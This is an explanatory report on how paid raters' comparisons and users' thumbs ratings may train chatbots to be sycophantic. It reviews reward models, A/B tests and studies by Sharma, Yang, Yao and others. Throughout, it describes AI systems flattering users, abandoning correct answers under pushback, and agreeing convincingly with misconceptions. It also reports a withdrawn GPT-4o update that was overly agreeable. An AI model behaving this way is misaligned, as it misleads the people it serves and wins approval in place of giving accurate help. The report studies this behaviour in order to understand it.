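# Paid Raters and User Thumbs Ratings as Sources of Sycophancy in Chatbots

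## What is sycophancy, and how do people's ratings train a chatbot?

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the situation calls for correction or qualification. Researchers trace part of it to training, which relies on people's ratings of the chatbot's answers. Some ratings come from paid workers, who usually compare two or more answers under written instructions. Others come from users, who can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer.

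Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is about to quit her job and open a bakery with her savings of $40,000. Her budget covers a year of rent and ingredients but leaves out wages, tax and an oven. She asks what the chatbot thinks. It might call the plan brave and well prepared and encourage her to quit, or it might wish her luck, point out the missing costs and advise her to redo the budget before she resigns. She needs the correction, but it's less clear whether she would give it a thumbs-up just after describing her dream. A paid worker who sees both answers side by side and has no stake in the bakery might choose differently.

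### Where agreement becomes sycophancy

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for a model that seeks human approval "in unwanted ways", but that phrase doesn't explain what makes them unwanted. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) more specifically defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which the model validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. If the baker's budget had been complete, an answer that called it sound would have been right. Nobody can tell from an answer alone whether it is sycophantic, because that also depends on whether the user had a point.

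*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses arithmetic to distinguish sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model repeats the 5, the agreement is sycophantic, whereas repeating a user's correct answer of 6 would be genuine agreement. For their main experiments, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under neutral wording, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

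Most of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked against a known correct answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore sort users' claims into seven classes, which include contested claims, claims of faith or value, and personal experiences that no outsider can verify. They also grade the chatbot's answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, with separate steps for omission and implicit validation. A chatbot that drafts the baker's resignation letter without mentioning the budget leaves her error uncorrected, even if it never explicitly agrees with her.

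*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling an answer sycophantic only when it meets three conditions. The user has expressed a belief, preference, assumption or view of herself; the answer moves towards it; and that move compromises accuracy, scrutiny of premises, calibrated uncertainty or something similar. Telling the baker that leaving a job is frightening counts as empathy because it compromises none of these. The evidence so far that annotators can apply this test comes from a pilot with 48 items.

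OpenAI's rules make a similar distinction. In the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) warns against acting like "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that ignores the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The acceptable and unacceptable answers are both warm, but only the acceptable one mentions the pattern and suggests an improvement.

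A chatbot can praise a user without agreeing with them, and the reverse. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) defines agreement as whether the model adopts the user's position, and praise as how highly it values the position or the person. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two are also separate inside the models. They located a direction in the model's internal activations for each behaviour and then pushed the activations along it. Pushing towards sycophantic agreement produced more false agreement but left praise and genuine agreement nearly unchanged, and this pattern held in three models. They tested mostly simple sums and facts, though results were similar in harder multi-turn conversations. Training could in principle increase flattery without increasing false agreement, so a study of ratings that measures only one of them is weak evidence about the other.

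### From predicting text to pleasing a rater

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a pretrained Llama model receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the right name, then continues with text about executive orders, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

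The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model example conversations with good answers, and it learns to answer questions in the same way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this stage for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 hired contractors wrote example answers, and the dataset held roughly 13,000 prompts.

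People's ratings shape a chatbot mainly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Any score used this way is called a reward signal. People cannot score millions of answers, so developers collect a smaller set of ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model only approximates the raters, and with enough training against it, a chatbot will produce answers that score well but that no rater would like. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues also penalised the chatbot for drifting far from its fine-tuned starting point.

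Some rewards don't need a rater. Lambert describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a standard stage of training, in which a program checks whether a sum is correct or whether code runs. No program can check whether the baker should resign, so for advice, feedback and conversation, developers still depend on people, or language models standing in for them, to judge what makes a good answer.

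In experiments, researchers often prefer a simpler way to use a reward model, called best-of-N sampling. They draw N answers to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score. If a chatbot praises the bakery plan in 30 percent of its answers, and the reward model always scores praise above correction, best-of-4 sampling returns praise about 76 percent of the time, because the chance that all four answers are corrections is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. Developers can also use the highest-scoring answers as new examples for supervised fine-tuning, a procedure known as rejection sampling.

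### How a comparison becomes a score

In a pairwise comparison a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model that learns from such choices is called a preference model. It reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

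The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability is 0.5 when answers A and B have equal scores, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's.

Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers to the baker, and 60 choose the praise. An untrained preference model might score both answers 0, which predicts an even split. Each comparison then raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other, by an amount proportional to the probability the model had given to the answer that wasn't chosen. As the score for praise rises, each vote for praise changes the scores less, and each vote for correction changes them more. The changes balance when the model predicts that 60 percent of raters will choose praise, because 60 votes weighted by 0.4 equal 40 votes weighted by 0.6. The scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is the log odds that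 a rater will prefer the praise to the correction. Only this difference matters, so scores of 5.41 and 5 give the same prediction as 0.41 and 0.

In practice, few pairs get 100 raters. Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and the preference model combines information from similar pairs where it can. Their contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so a 40 percent minority is not unusual. The label also doesn't record why raters chose an answer. Sixty raters may have liked the praising answer for its tone, length or clarity, and the preference model receives the same label in every case.

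### How a thumbs-up becomes a score

A thumbs rating concerns one answer, with nothing beside it for comparison. The natural model for such data is a classifier, which estimates the probability that an answer will draw a given reaction. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of how Meta trained the characters in its social chat products, used this form. The classifier reads the conversation x and the answer y and produces a score u(x, y), and σ(u) is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. The label s is 1 if the user gave one and 0 if not. Training minimises

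−[s log σ(u) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(u))]

which is small when the classifier gave a high probability to what in fact happened.

Suppose 1,000 users each receive an answer much like the praise for the bakery, and 12 press thumbs-up. Another 1,000 receive an answer like the correction, and 8 press thumbs-up. A well-fitted classifier predicts a 1.2 percent chance of a thumbs-up for praise and 0.8 percent for correction. The underlying scores are about −4.41 and −4.82, a gap of 0.41, the same as in the example with paid raters.

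The gaps are equal in size but come from different kinds of comparison. Each paid rater saw both answers to one prompt, so the gap in the preference model reflects the answers and the raters' taste. No user saw both answers, so the other gap may also arise because the people who received praise had better plans, or were in a better mood and readier to click. The zeros are also ambiguous, because a user who disliked the answer counts the same as one who found it useful and closed the window without rating it. Developers can reduce this ambiguity by training another classifier on thumbs-down ratings, as Nie and colleagues did, or by keeping only the answers that users rated up or down.

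Users don't rate most chatbot messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's AI assistant, which users gave to about 0.1 percent of messages. They built a training set of a million examples and raised the share of loved answers to 10 percent so that the classifier had enough positive cases to learn from.

Han and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from labels on single answers instead of comparisons. They took a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which paid workers had compared pairs of answers, and randomly removed one answer from each pair. They labeled the remaining answer 1 if the worker had preferred it and 0 if the worker had rejected it. A classifier trained on these labels was only 3 percent less accurate at picking the preferred answer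 in new pairs than a Bradley-Terry model trained on whole pairs, so the change of format made little difference. But every label still came from a paid worker who had seen both answers, so the experiment didn't test the effect of changing who rates. If a chatbot learns something from thumbs ratings that it doesn't learn from paid comparisons, the cause is more likely to be who gives the ratings, which answers they rate, and when they rate them than the format of the labels.

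### Weights, A/B tests and the decision to launch

Developers rarely train on one reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the things the company wants its signals to capture: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Developers weight each signal, and in the simplest scheme the total reward is the weighted sum.

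The weights on the reward signals can decide which answer scores higher overall. If a main reward signal scores the baker's correction 0.5 higher than the praise, and a thumbs signal scores the praise 1.0 higher, then weights of 0.8 and 0.2 put the correction ahead by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. With the same scores, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 put the praise ahead by 0.1. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model with fixed weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the Love classifier. Nie and colleagues gave user signals a smaller role. They used a preference model that learned from trained annotators as the main reward because they found click data noisy even after heavy filtering. In the end they used the thumbs-up classifier only to select examples by rejection sampling.

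Users' ratings can also influence a chatbot after training, through A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current model or a candidate and compares how the two groups behave. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the model. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10 percent of traffic for a week and measured the percentage change in engagement. If users of the old model were active on an average of 2.0 days that week and users of the new one on 2.1, the increase would be 5 percent. OpenAI runs its tests on a small number of ChatGPT users and looks at thumbs ratings, usage patterns, and users' side-by-side choices between answers. It uses the results to help decide whether to launch the new model.

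Thumbs ratings can therefore be used twice, once in the reward and again in the test. A chatbot trained to favour answers people like right away will tend to do well in a test that measures the same thing, so the test gives little protection against faults in the ratings.

The best-known research on ratings and sycophancy, including that of Sharma and colleagues, examined paid workers' comparisons and the preference models that learn from them. Can developers use that evidence to predict how users' thumbs ratings will affect a chatbot? The question mattered in practice in April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update whose training had added thumbs data to the reward. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "overly flattering or agreeable". If the earlier studies could have predicted that result, developers can learn of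 such a danger before they train on thumbs data. Otherwise, they have to study users' ratings directly.

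## Do paid raters and preference models reward agreement?

Researchers suspected that ratings would teach models to please people before anyone had measured the effect. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares people training a powerful AI system to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave in a trial. Some candidates, whom Cotra calls Sycophants, will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and the child can't easily tell them from those who would look after the company. Cotra argued that a model that earns high scores from human evaluators may likewise have learned to pursue approval itself. Evaluators will sometimes mistakenly approve of something that only looks good. For example, a model that gives financial advice might put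 its customers into a Ponzi scheme because the returns look excellent.

Cotra was writing about future systems far more capable than the chatbots of the time, and she offered an analogy but no data. Her argument depends on the claims that evaluators sometimes reward a pleasing answer over a better one, and that training on their judgements makes a model more sycophantic. But researchers can test both claims on ordinary chatbots, and the evidence for the first has held up better.

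Perez and colleagues tested the second claim in 2022, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Each prompt gives an invented user's biography, including an opinion, and then asks the model to choose between two options. For example, Mark, a language researcher who thinks that research on interpreting AI models is valuable, asks whether the model agrees that most of this research is on the wrong track. Other users ask about philosophy or politics. A model that ignored the biographies would side with the user about half the time. Large models sided with the user more often than that, but they already did so after pretraining, and training on people's ratings did not change the tendency.

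That result didn't settle the matter. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 rerun of one of these tests on OpenAI's pretrained models found little or no sycophancy, and that only models with later instruction training clearly agreed with the user. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reported that sycophancy rose after supervised fine-tuning, which involves no ratings. Google's Flan-PaLM-8B repeated the user's opinion 26 percent more often than PaLM-8B, its pretrained version. None of these tests examined the ratings themselves.

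### The choices of Anthropic's raters

Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs of answers at random from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset that other researchers re-analysed in 2026. To find out why paid workers had preferred one answer in each pair, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two on 23 features. It judged, for example, which answer was more truthful, better written, funnier or more assertive, and which better matched the user's views.

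Each of these verdicts became a number, φ. It was +1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were equal. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the workers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and each α is the weight of one feature. A feature with a weight of 0 does not affect the choice. The researchers began by assuming that every weight was close to 0 and as likely to be negative as positive, so only a consistent pattern in the data could produce a large weight.

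The regression used only a short list of features, but it predicted the worker's choice in 71.3 percent of the pairs held back for testing. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same dataset did only slightly better, at about 72 percent.

Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of which answer won. Its exact rank was less certain, because assertiveness sometimes came first when the researchers refitted the regression on six subsets of the data or left out single features. The workers rewarded truthfulness too. No single feature had a large effect. With everything else equal, the strongest ones raised an answer's chance of winning from 50 to about 56 percent. As a difference in scores, that is ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24, a little over half the gap of 0.41 between praise and correction in the bakery example.

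If agreement and truthfulness had equal weights, workers choosing between a more agreeable answer and a more truthful one would split evenly. A positive weight on agreement therefore does not by itself show that these workers would choose praise over a needed correction.

The measure of agreement was also too broad. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", but a preference can be a good reason to change an answer. If a user says she is vegetarian, a recipe without meat agrees with her better than one with bacon. The regression took some account of whether the user was right, because truthfulness was a separate feature, but it couldn't separate flattery from doing what the user asked. The regression also relied on correlations in existing data. Nobody had varied how agreeable an answer was while keeping the rest fixed, so some quality missing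 from the list of features could explain part of the effect.

### Optimising against a preference model

If a preference model learns from comparisons like these, it may score agreement too highly, and a chatbot trained on its scores may become more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested this with three measures they had first used on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

The first type is feedback sycophancy. A user asks for comments on an argument, a poem or a solution to a math problem, and mentions that she likes or dislikes it. The researchers measure how much more often the comments become positive when she likes the text than when she dislikes it. Answer sycophancy is the change in a model's accuracy when the user suggests an answer to a factual question. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27 percent (for Meta's Llama 2), even though the user added that she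 really wasn't sure. For mimicry sycophancy, the user attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the researchers count how often the assistant discusses the poem without correcting her. They used only poems whose real authors the assistant could name when asked.

The first experiment used best-of-N sampling with the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. It had learned from people's judgements of helpfulness, including some of the hh-rlhf data, and from AI judgements of harmlessness. For each prompt, the researchers drew 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. The preference model then picked the best of N answers, for N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as N increased, whereas sycophancy would have risen if the preference model had favoured sycophantic answers overall.

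The same preference model could have reduced sycophancy further. In another version of the experiment, the researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for accurate answers and tells the assistant to ignore her opinions or mistakes. With this addition, the preference model consistently picked less sycophantic answers. It could evidently identify some better answers that it did not normally score highest. Perhaps written instructions have a similar effect on human raters, but this experiment tested only a model.

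The second experiment followed Claude 2 through reinforcement learning against the same preference model. This time feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. Mimicry had fallen under best-of-N sampling, so the preference model alone can't explain why it rose here. Unlike best-of-N sampling, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, using the developer's own mix of prompts. The two experiments also started from different models. Sharma and colleagues did not determine which of these differences mattered.

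They repeated the measurements on an older Anthropic model, trained against a different preference model that had also learned partly from hh-rlhf. Feedback and answer sycophancy rose, and mimicry showed no clear trend. Feedback sycophancy was the only measure that rose in both runs. It is also the closest of the three to flattery, because the model praises a text more when the user says she likes it or wrote it.

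Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. The researchers pointed out that a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it away, but this one did not. Their experiments don't explain how a small bias in ratings could become a large one in the chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) is an example of theoretical work on that question.

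### When the user is wrong

In most of the hh-rlhf pairs, agreeing with the user and telling the truth need not conflict, so Sharma and colleagues designed their third experiment to make them conflict. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to them. The easiest level includes the claim that vaccines are dangerous, and the hardest includes the claims that the sun is yellow when viewed from space and that a tangent touches a curve at exactly one point. The researchers checked the list with web searches and GPT-4 but warned that a few of the statements might be true.

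Each misconception had three possible answers. One corrected the user without details, one corrected her and explained why she was wrong, and one agreed with her convincingly. To find persuasive versions of the sycophantic answer, the researchers sampled 4,096 candidates and kept the one that an earlier preference model scored highest.

Claude 2's preference model scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction for 95 percent of the misconceptions. The bare correction gave no reasons, which may have lowered its score. The model usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer. The two came close only on the hardest misconceptions, where the sycophantic answer scored higher in 45 percent of cases. These results suggest that including an explanation affected the score more than agreeing with the user did.

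Paid workers then compared the explained corrections with the sycophantic answers, with five workers judging each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The researchers had barred them from checking facts, online or otherwise, to see how well people judge answers outside their expertise.

None of these workers was the user who had stated the misconception. A worker who picked the wrong answer had most likely either found its argument convincing or shared the misconception. The experiment is therefore better evidence that raters lack knowledge than that they like agreement. Sharma and colleagues expected these independent workers to give more reliable feedback than the user would. If they were right, the result may understate how often a mistaken user would prefer the sycophantic answer, but they didn't ask any mistaken users.

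In a last test, the researchers prompted the helpful-only Claude 1.3 to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception. They compared Claude 2's preference model with an ideal judge that always scores a truthful answer above a sycophantic one. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model's top choice was sycophantic about 75 percent of the time. The ideal judge's was sycophantic about 25 percent of the time, presumably because none of the 4,096 answers in those cases corrected the user. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the preference model scored a sycophantic answer above every truthful one available.

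The prompt had asked for sycophancy, so the 75 percent figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead its users. Across all the misconceptions, using the preference model to select answers made them more truthful. The same preference model can improve a very sycophantic chatbot and still reward sycophancy in particular cases, so its effect depends partly on the chatbot developers start with.

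### Three open model families, stage by stage

That starting point matters if part of the sycophancy comes from earlier training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured how much sycophancy models show before any preference training. They used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three families of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The developers had released copies from each stage of training, along with most of the training data.

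At the preference stage, the three families' developers used direct preference optimisation or a close variant, which trains the chatbot directly on pairwise comparisons, without a separate preference model. This training makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

Yang and colleagues gave every copy three tests. The factual test, SycEval, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when a user argues for a wrong one. The opinion test is the one from Perez and colleagues. The social test, ELEPHANT, includes requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It counts, among other things, how often answers validate the user's feelings, avoid clear guidance or accept a questionable premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers in each test.

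| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
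| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Every model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average over all nine was a rise of about 0.3 points. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion test, came later, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

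These numbers are strong evidence against the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in these models. But the 92 percent figure sometimes understates preference training's contribution. On the opinion test, 50 percent is neutral, and the pretrained models already scored over 70. Tülu 3's score rose by 19.9 points between pretraining and the end of preference training, and 7.2 of those points, more than a third, came from preference training.

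Some results within the social test also changed more than the averages did. When Reddit users had judged a poster to be in the wrong, OLMo 3 validated the poster's feelings in 74.0 percent of answers after supervised fine-tuning and 87.6 percent after preference training. The rate fell in the other two families, by 9.7 percentage points for SmolLM3 and 4.5 for Tülu 3. People who answered the same posts validated the poster 6.7 percent of the time, far less than any of the three models did after supervised fine-tuning.

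Yang and colleagues then searched the training data for the source. In each final model, they found a direction in the internal activations that separates agreeing with a user's stated opinion from disagreeing with it, and measured how strongly each training example activated it. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training had broadly similar scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family also came from supervised fine-tuning.

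In the preference data, the preferred answers scored higher on sycophancy, on average, than the rejected ones in all three families. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that the comparisons in hh-rlhf lean slightly towards sycophancy. But training these models on such comparisons often did not raise their sycophancy scores.

The activation scores are a rough measure. Tülu 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of math problems about invented people, such as a Mr. Johnson who takes his three children to a swimming pool, and these don't seem sycophantic. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring datasets often contain named people and cheerful words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a friendly tone. The three tests are stronger evidence because they measure what the models wrote.

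### A firm answer can hide a strong influence

In an October 2026 study, Yao and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about the origin of sycophancy partly because of how they measure it. Many tests count how often a model changes its answer after a user suggests another one. That number depends both on how much the suggestion influences the model and on how strongly the model favoured its own answer beforehand.

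Yao and colleagues separate the two using multiple-choice questions, for which they can read the probability that the model gives to each option. The model's initial lead is

gap₀ = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

They recalculate the difference after adding a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". The push is how much the lead has shrunk. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the initial lead.

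Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 60 percent and the user's suggested answer 30 percent, so the log ratio between them is ln(60/30), or about 0.7. A second model gives its own answer 95 percent and the suggested answer 1 percent, for a log ratio of about 4.6. If the user's claim lowers both log ratios by 2, the first model changes its answer but the second doesn't. A test that counts changed answers would rate the second model as less sycophantic, even though the claim moved both by the same amount.

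This matters because post-training makes models much firmer in their answers. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20. The released models often changed their answers less than the pretrained ones did, even though suggestions pushed them at least as hard.

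After separating lead from push, the researchers found two behaviours with different origins. The first is deference to a claim that accompanies the question. Every pretrained model gave more weight to a professor's claim than to that of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Later training changed how strongly the models responded but mostly preserved their ranking of the different types of claim. The researchers compared ten pairs of claim types, such as professor against unreliable stranger, for each line of models and each set of questions. The pretrained and released versions gave more weight to the same type in 196 of 200 cases.

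The second behaviour appears when the user replies to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the answers they were least confident in, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they were most confident in. They abandoned even more when the user suggested another answer. Models given further training after pretraining adopted the user's answer on 12 to 52 percent of questions when the user wrote "I think the answer is X" before the question, and on 61 to 100 percent when the user wrote it in reply to the model's answer.

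Yang and colleagues' factual test mixes these behaviours, since half of its challenges come before the question and half after the model has answered. It also counts changed answers without adjusting for firmness. The drop in all three families between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning may therefore mean only that the models had become firmer, which may also explain some of the later changes. The opinion and social tests are less open to this objection because they don't count how often a model abandons a correct answer.

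Yao and colleagues found that the effect of preference training on giving way in conversation varied by model. Tülu 3 gave way most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced the tendency. In OLMo 2, an earlier relative of OLMo 3, the tendency grew at every stage. Another 2026 study, which they cite, found that giving way under similar challenges grows mainly during preference training. All of these results concern whether a model changes its multiple-choice answer, so they are weak evidence about praise or about advice like the baker's.

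### Where the open models' preferences came from

Much of the preference data used to train these models did not come from people, so *Don't Blame The Preferences* is weaker evidence that human ratings are largely blameless than its title suggests. *Tulu 3* (2024), the developers' account of the model family, reports that GPT-4o judged the answers. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), GPT-4o scored several answers to each of 271,000 prompts, with the highest-scoring answer becoming the preferred one and a lower-scoring answer becoming the rejected one.

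SmolLM3's developers drew on the same collection. The name of one part of their data mentions a large Qwen model from Alibaba and a much smaller one, which suggests that they paired answers from the two. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes a similar method that needs no judge, because it treats every answer from one small model as better than the answer from an even smaller one. Such pairs record which model wrote each answer, but not which answer a person preferred.

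Human ratings could still have influenced these models indirectly. GPT-4o was trained on people's ratings, so its judgements may carry some of their biases. The examples used for supervised fine-tuning may carry the same biases. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizeable share of these examples, and those models had already been through preference training. A small model trained on their answers could copy sycophancy that they had learned from raters. The sycophancy would then first appear during supervised fine-tuning, even though ratings had helped to cause it.

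In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues found that the Stanford Human Preferences data, which come from votes on Reddit comments, activated the sycophancy direction less than either the fine-tuning data or the preference data did. This is some evidence that writing people vote on is less sycophantic than writing by AI models. But a low overall average doesn't show whether voters preferred the more agreeable of two comments, and a preference model learns from that choice.

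The open models show that a chatbot can become very sycophantic before it learns from preferences, and without any thumbs ratings from its own users. Flattery in a finished chatbot therefore doesn't show that its users' ratings caused it. To find that out, developers would have to compare versions trained with and without those ratings but otherwise identical.

The same models can't show what would happen if developers added user ratings. GPT-4o scored answers to questions it had not asked, and it had no plans or feelings at stake in the advice. Users' thumbs ratings could favour praise more or less strongly than GPT-4o's scores did. The effect would also depend on how much weight developers gave the ratings and how long they trained. These open models made a single pass through a fixed set of pairs, whereas a company with a popular chatbot can keep collecting new ratings.

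A high score after supervised fine-tuning may still leave considerable room for ratings to make sycophancy worse, because the social test records whether an answer validates the user, but not how strongly. If the baker's chatbot went from calling her plan promising to calling it brilliant, the score would stay the same.

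## How does a paid rater's task differ from a user's click?

Research on paid raters can predict what thumbs ratings reward only if paid raters and users judge answers in similar ways. Both may read the same answer, but a paid rater follows instructions, usually has another answer to compare it with, and has no use for either afterward. A user wants help with something of her own, and rating the answer is optional.

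### Contractors who judged strangers' requests

Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to the same prompt and wrote replies to delicate requests. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise offensive language. The researchers flagged and ranked the same material and looked for roughly 75 percent agreement, so people who already judged answers much as OpenAI's researchers did were more likely to pass. Successful candidates then received training, detailed written instructions and a chat room where researchers answered their questions.

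About 80 percent of the prompts used to train the preference model came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the rest. A contractor who received a customer's prompt had to infer what the customer wanted, without knowing why they had asked or what they would do with the answer. She could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Requests like the baker's were rare, since only about 4 percent of the test prompts asked for advice.

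The instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT define "helpful" and "truthful". A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps her solve her task. It uses clear language, doesn't ramble, and addresses the question she meant to ask even if she worded it badly. A truthful answer contains accurate information and doesn't mislead her. In one example, which comes close to a test for sycophancy, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. Contractors learn that the answer should tell her the premise is wrong, and that calling the reason unclear isn't enough.

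In that evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness usually took priority over helpfulness. But Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when making the comparisons that trained the model. A contractor who thought the baker mainly wanted encouragement might have chosen the praise under the training rules and the correction under the evaluation rules.

Instructions can also affect a chatbot in ways its developers don't intend. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with clear answers. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, though they didn't test the explanation by changing the instructions.

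### Workers who wrote the requests themselves

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the hh-rlhf dataset. For the helpfulness part, workers talked with a chatbot about anything they liked. They saw two answers to each of their messages, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers also indicated how strongly they preferred an answer, and the researchers discarded the weakest preferences.

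Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Bai and colleagues invited experienced workers based in the United States and found that about 20 of them had produced roughly 80 percent of the data. They read these workers' conversations and kept working with those whose writing was varied and sophisticated. With freelancers from Upwork, the core group grew to around 30. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge answers well, and they did not select anyone for the quality of their choices.

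The researchers mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, but told them that "lying isn't helpful". A separate page of longer instructions asked workers to check specific claims, to distrust statistics and web links, and to look for the kind of help that a friend or an expert would give, which might include empathy and understanding for someone in a difficult personal situation. The researchers didn't expect much fact-checking. Workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have caught with one click.

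### How far the raters agreed

In a sample of about 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers and workers chose the same answer only about 63 percent of the time. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's doesn't measure agreement with researchers.

Neither figure is a measure of accuracy. Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

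P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 73 percent then corresponds to a p of about 0.84, the probability that each rater is right. But raters are not independent if they share a taste for praise. If every rater always chose the more flattering answer, they would agree 100 percent of the time, so high agreement is not evidence that raters resist flattery.

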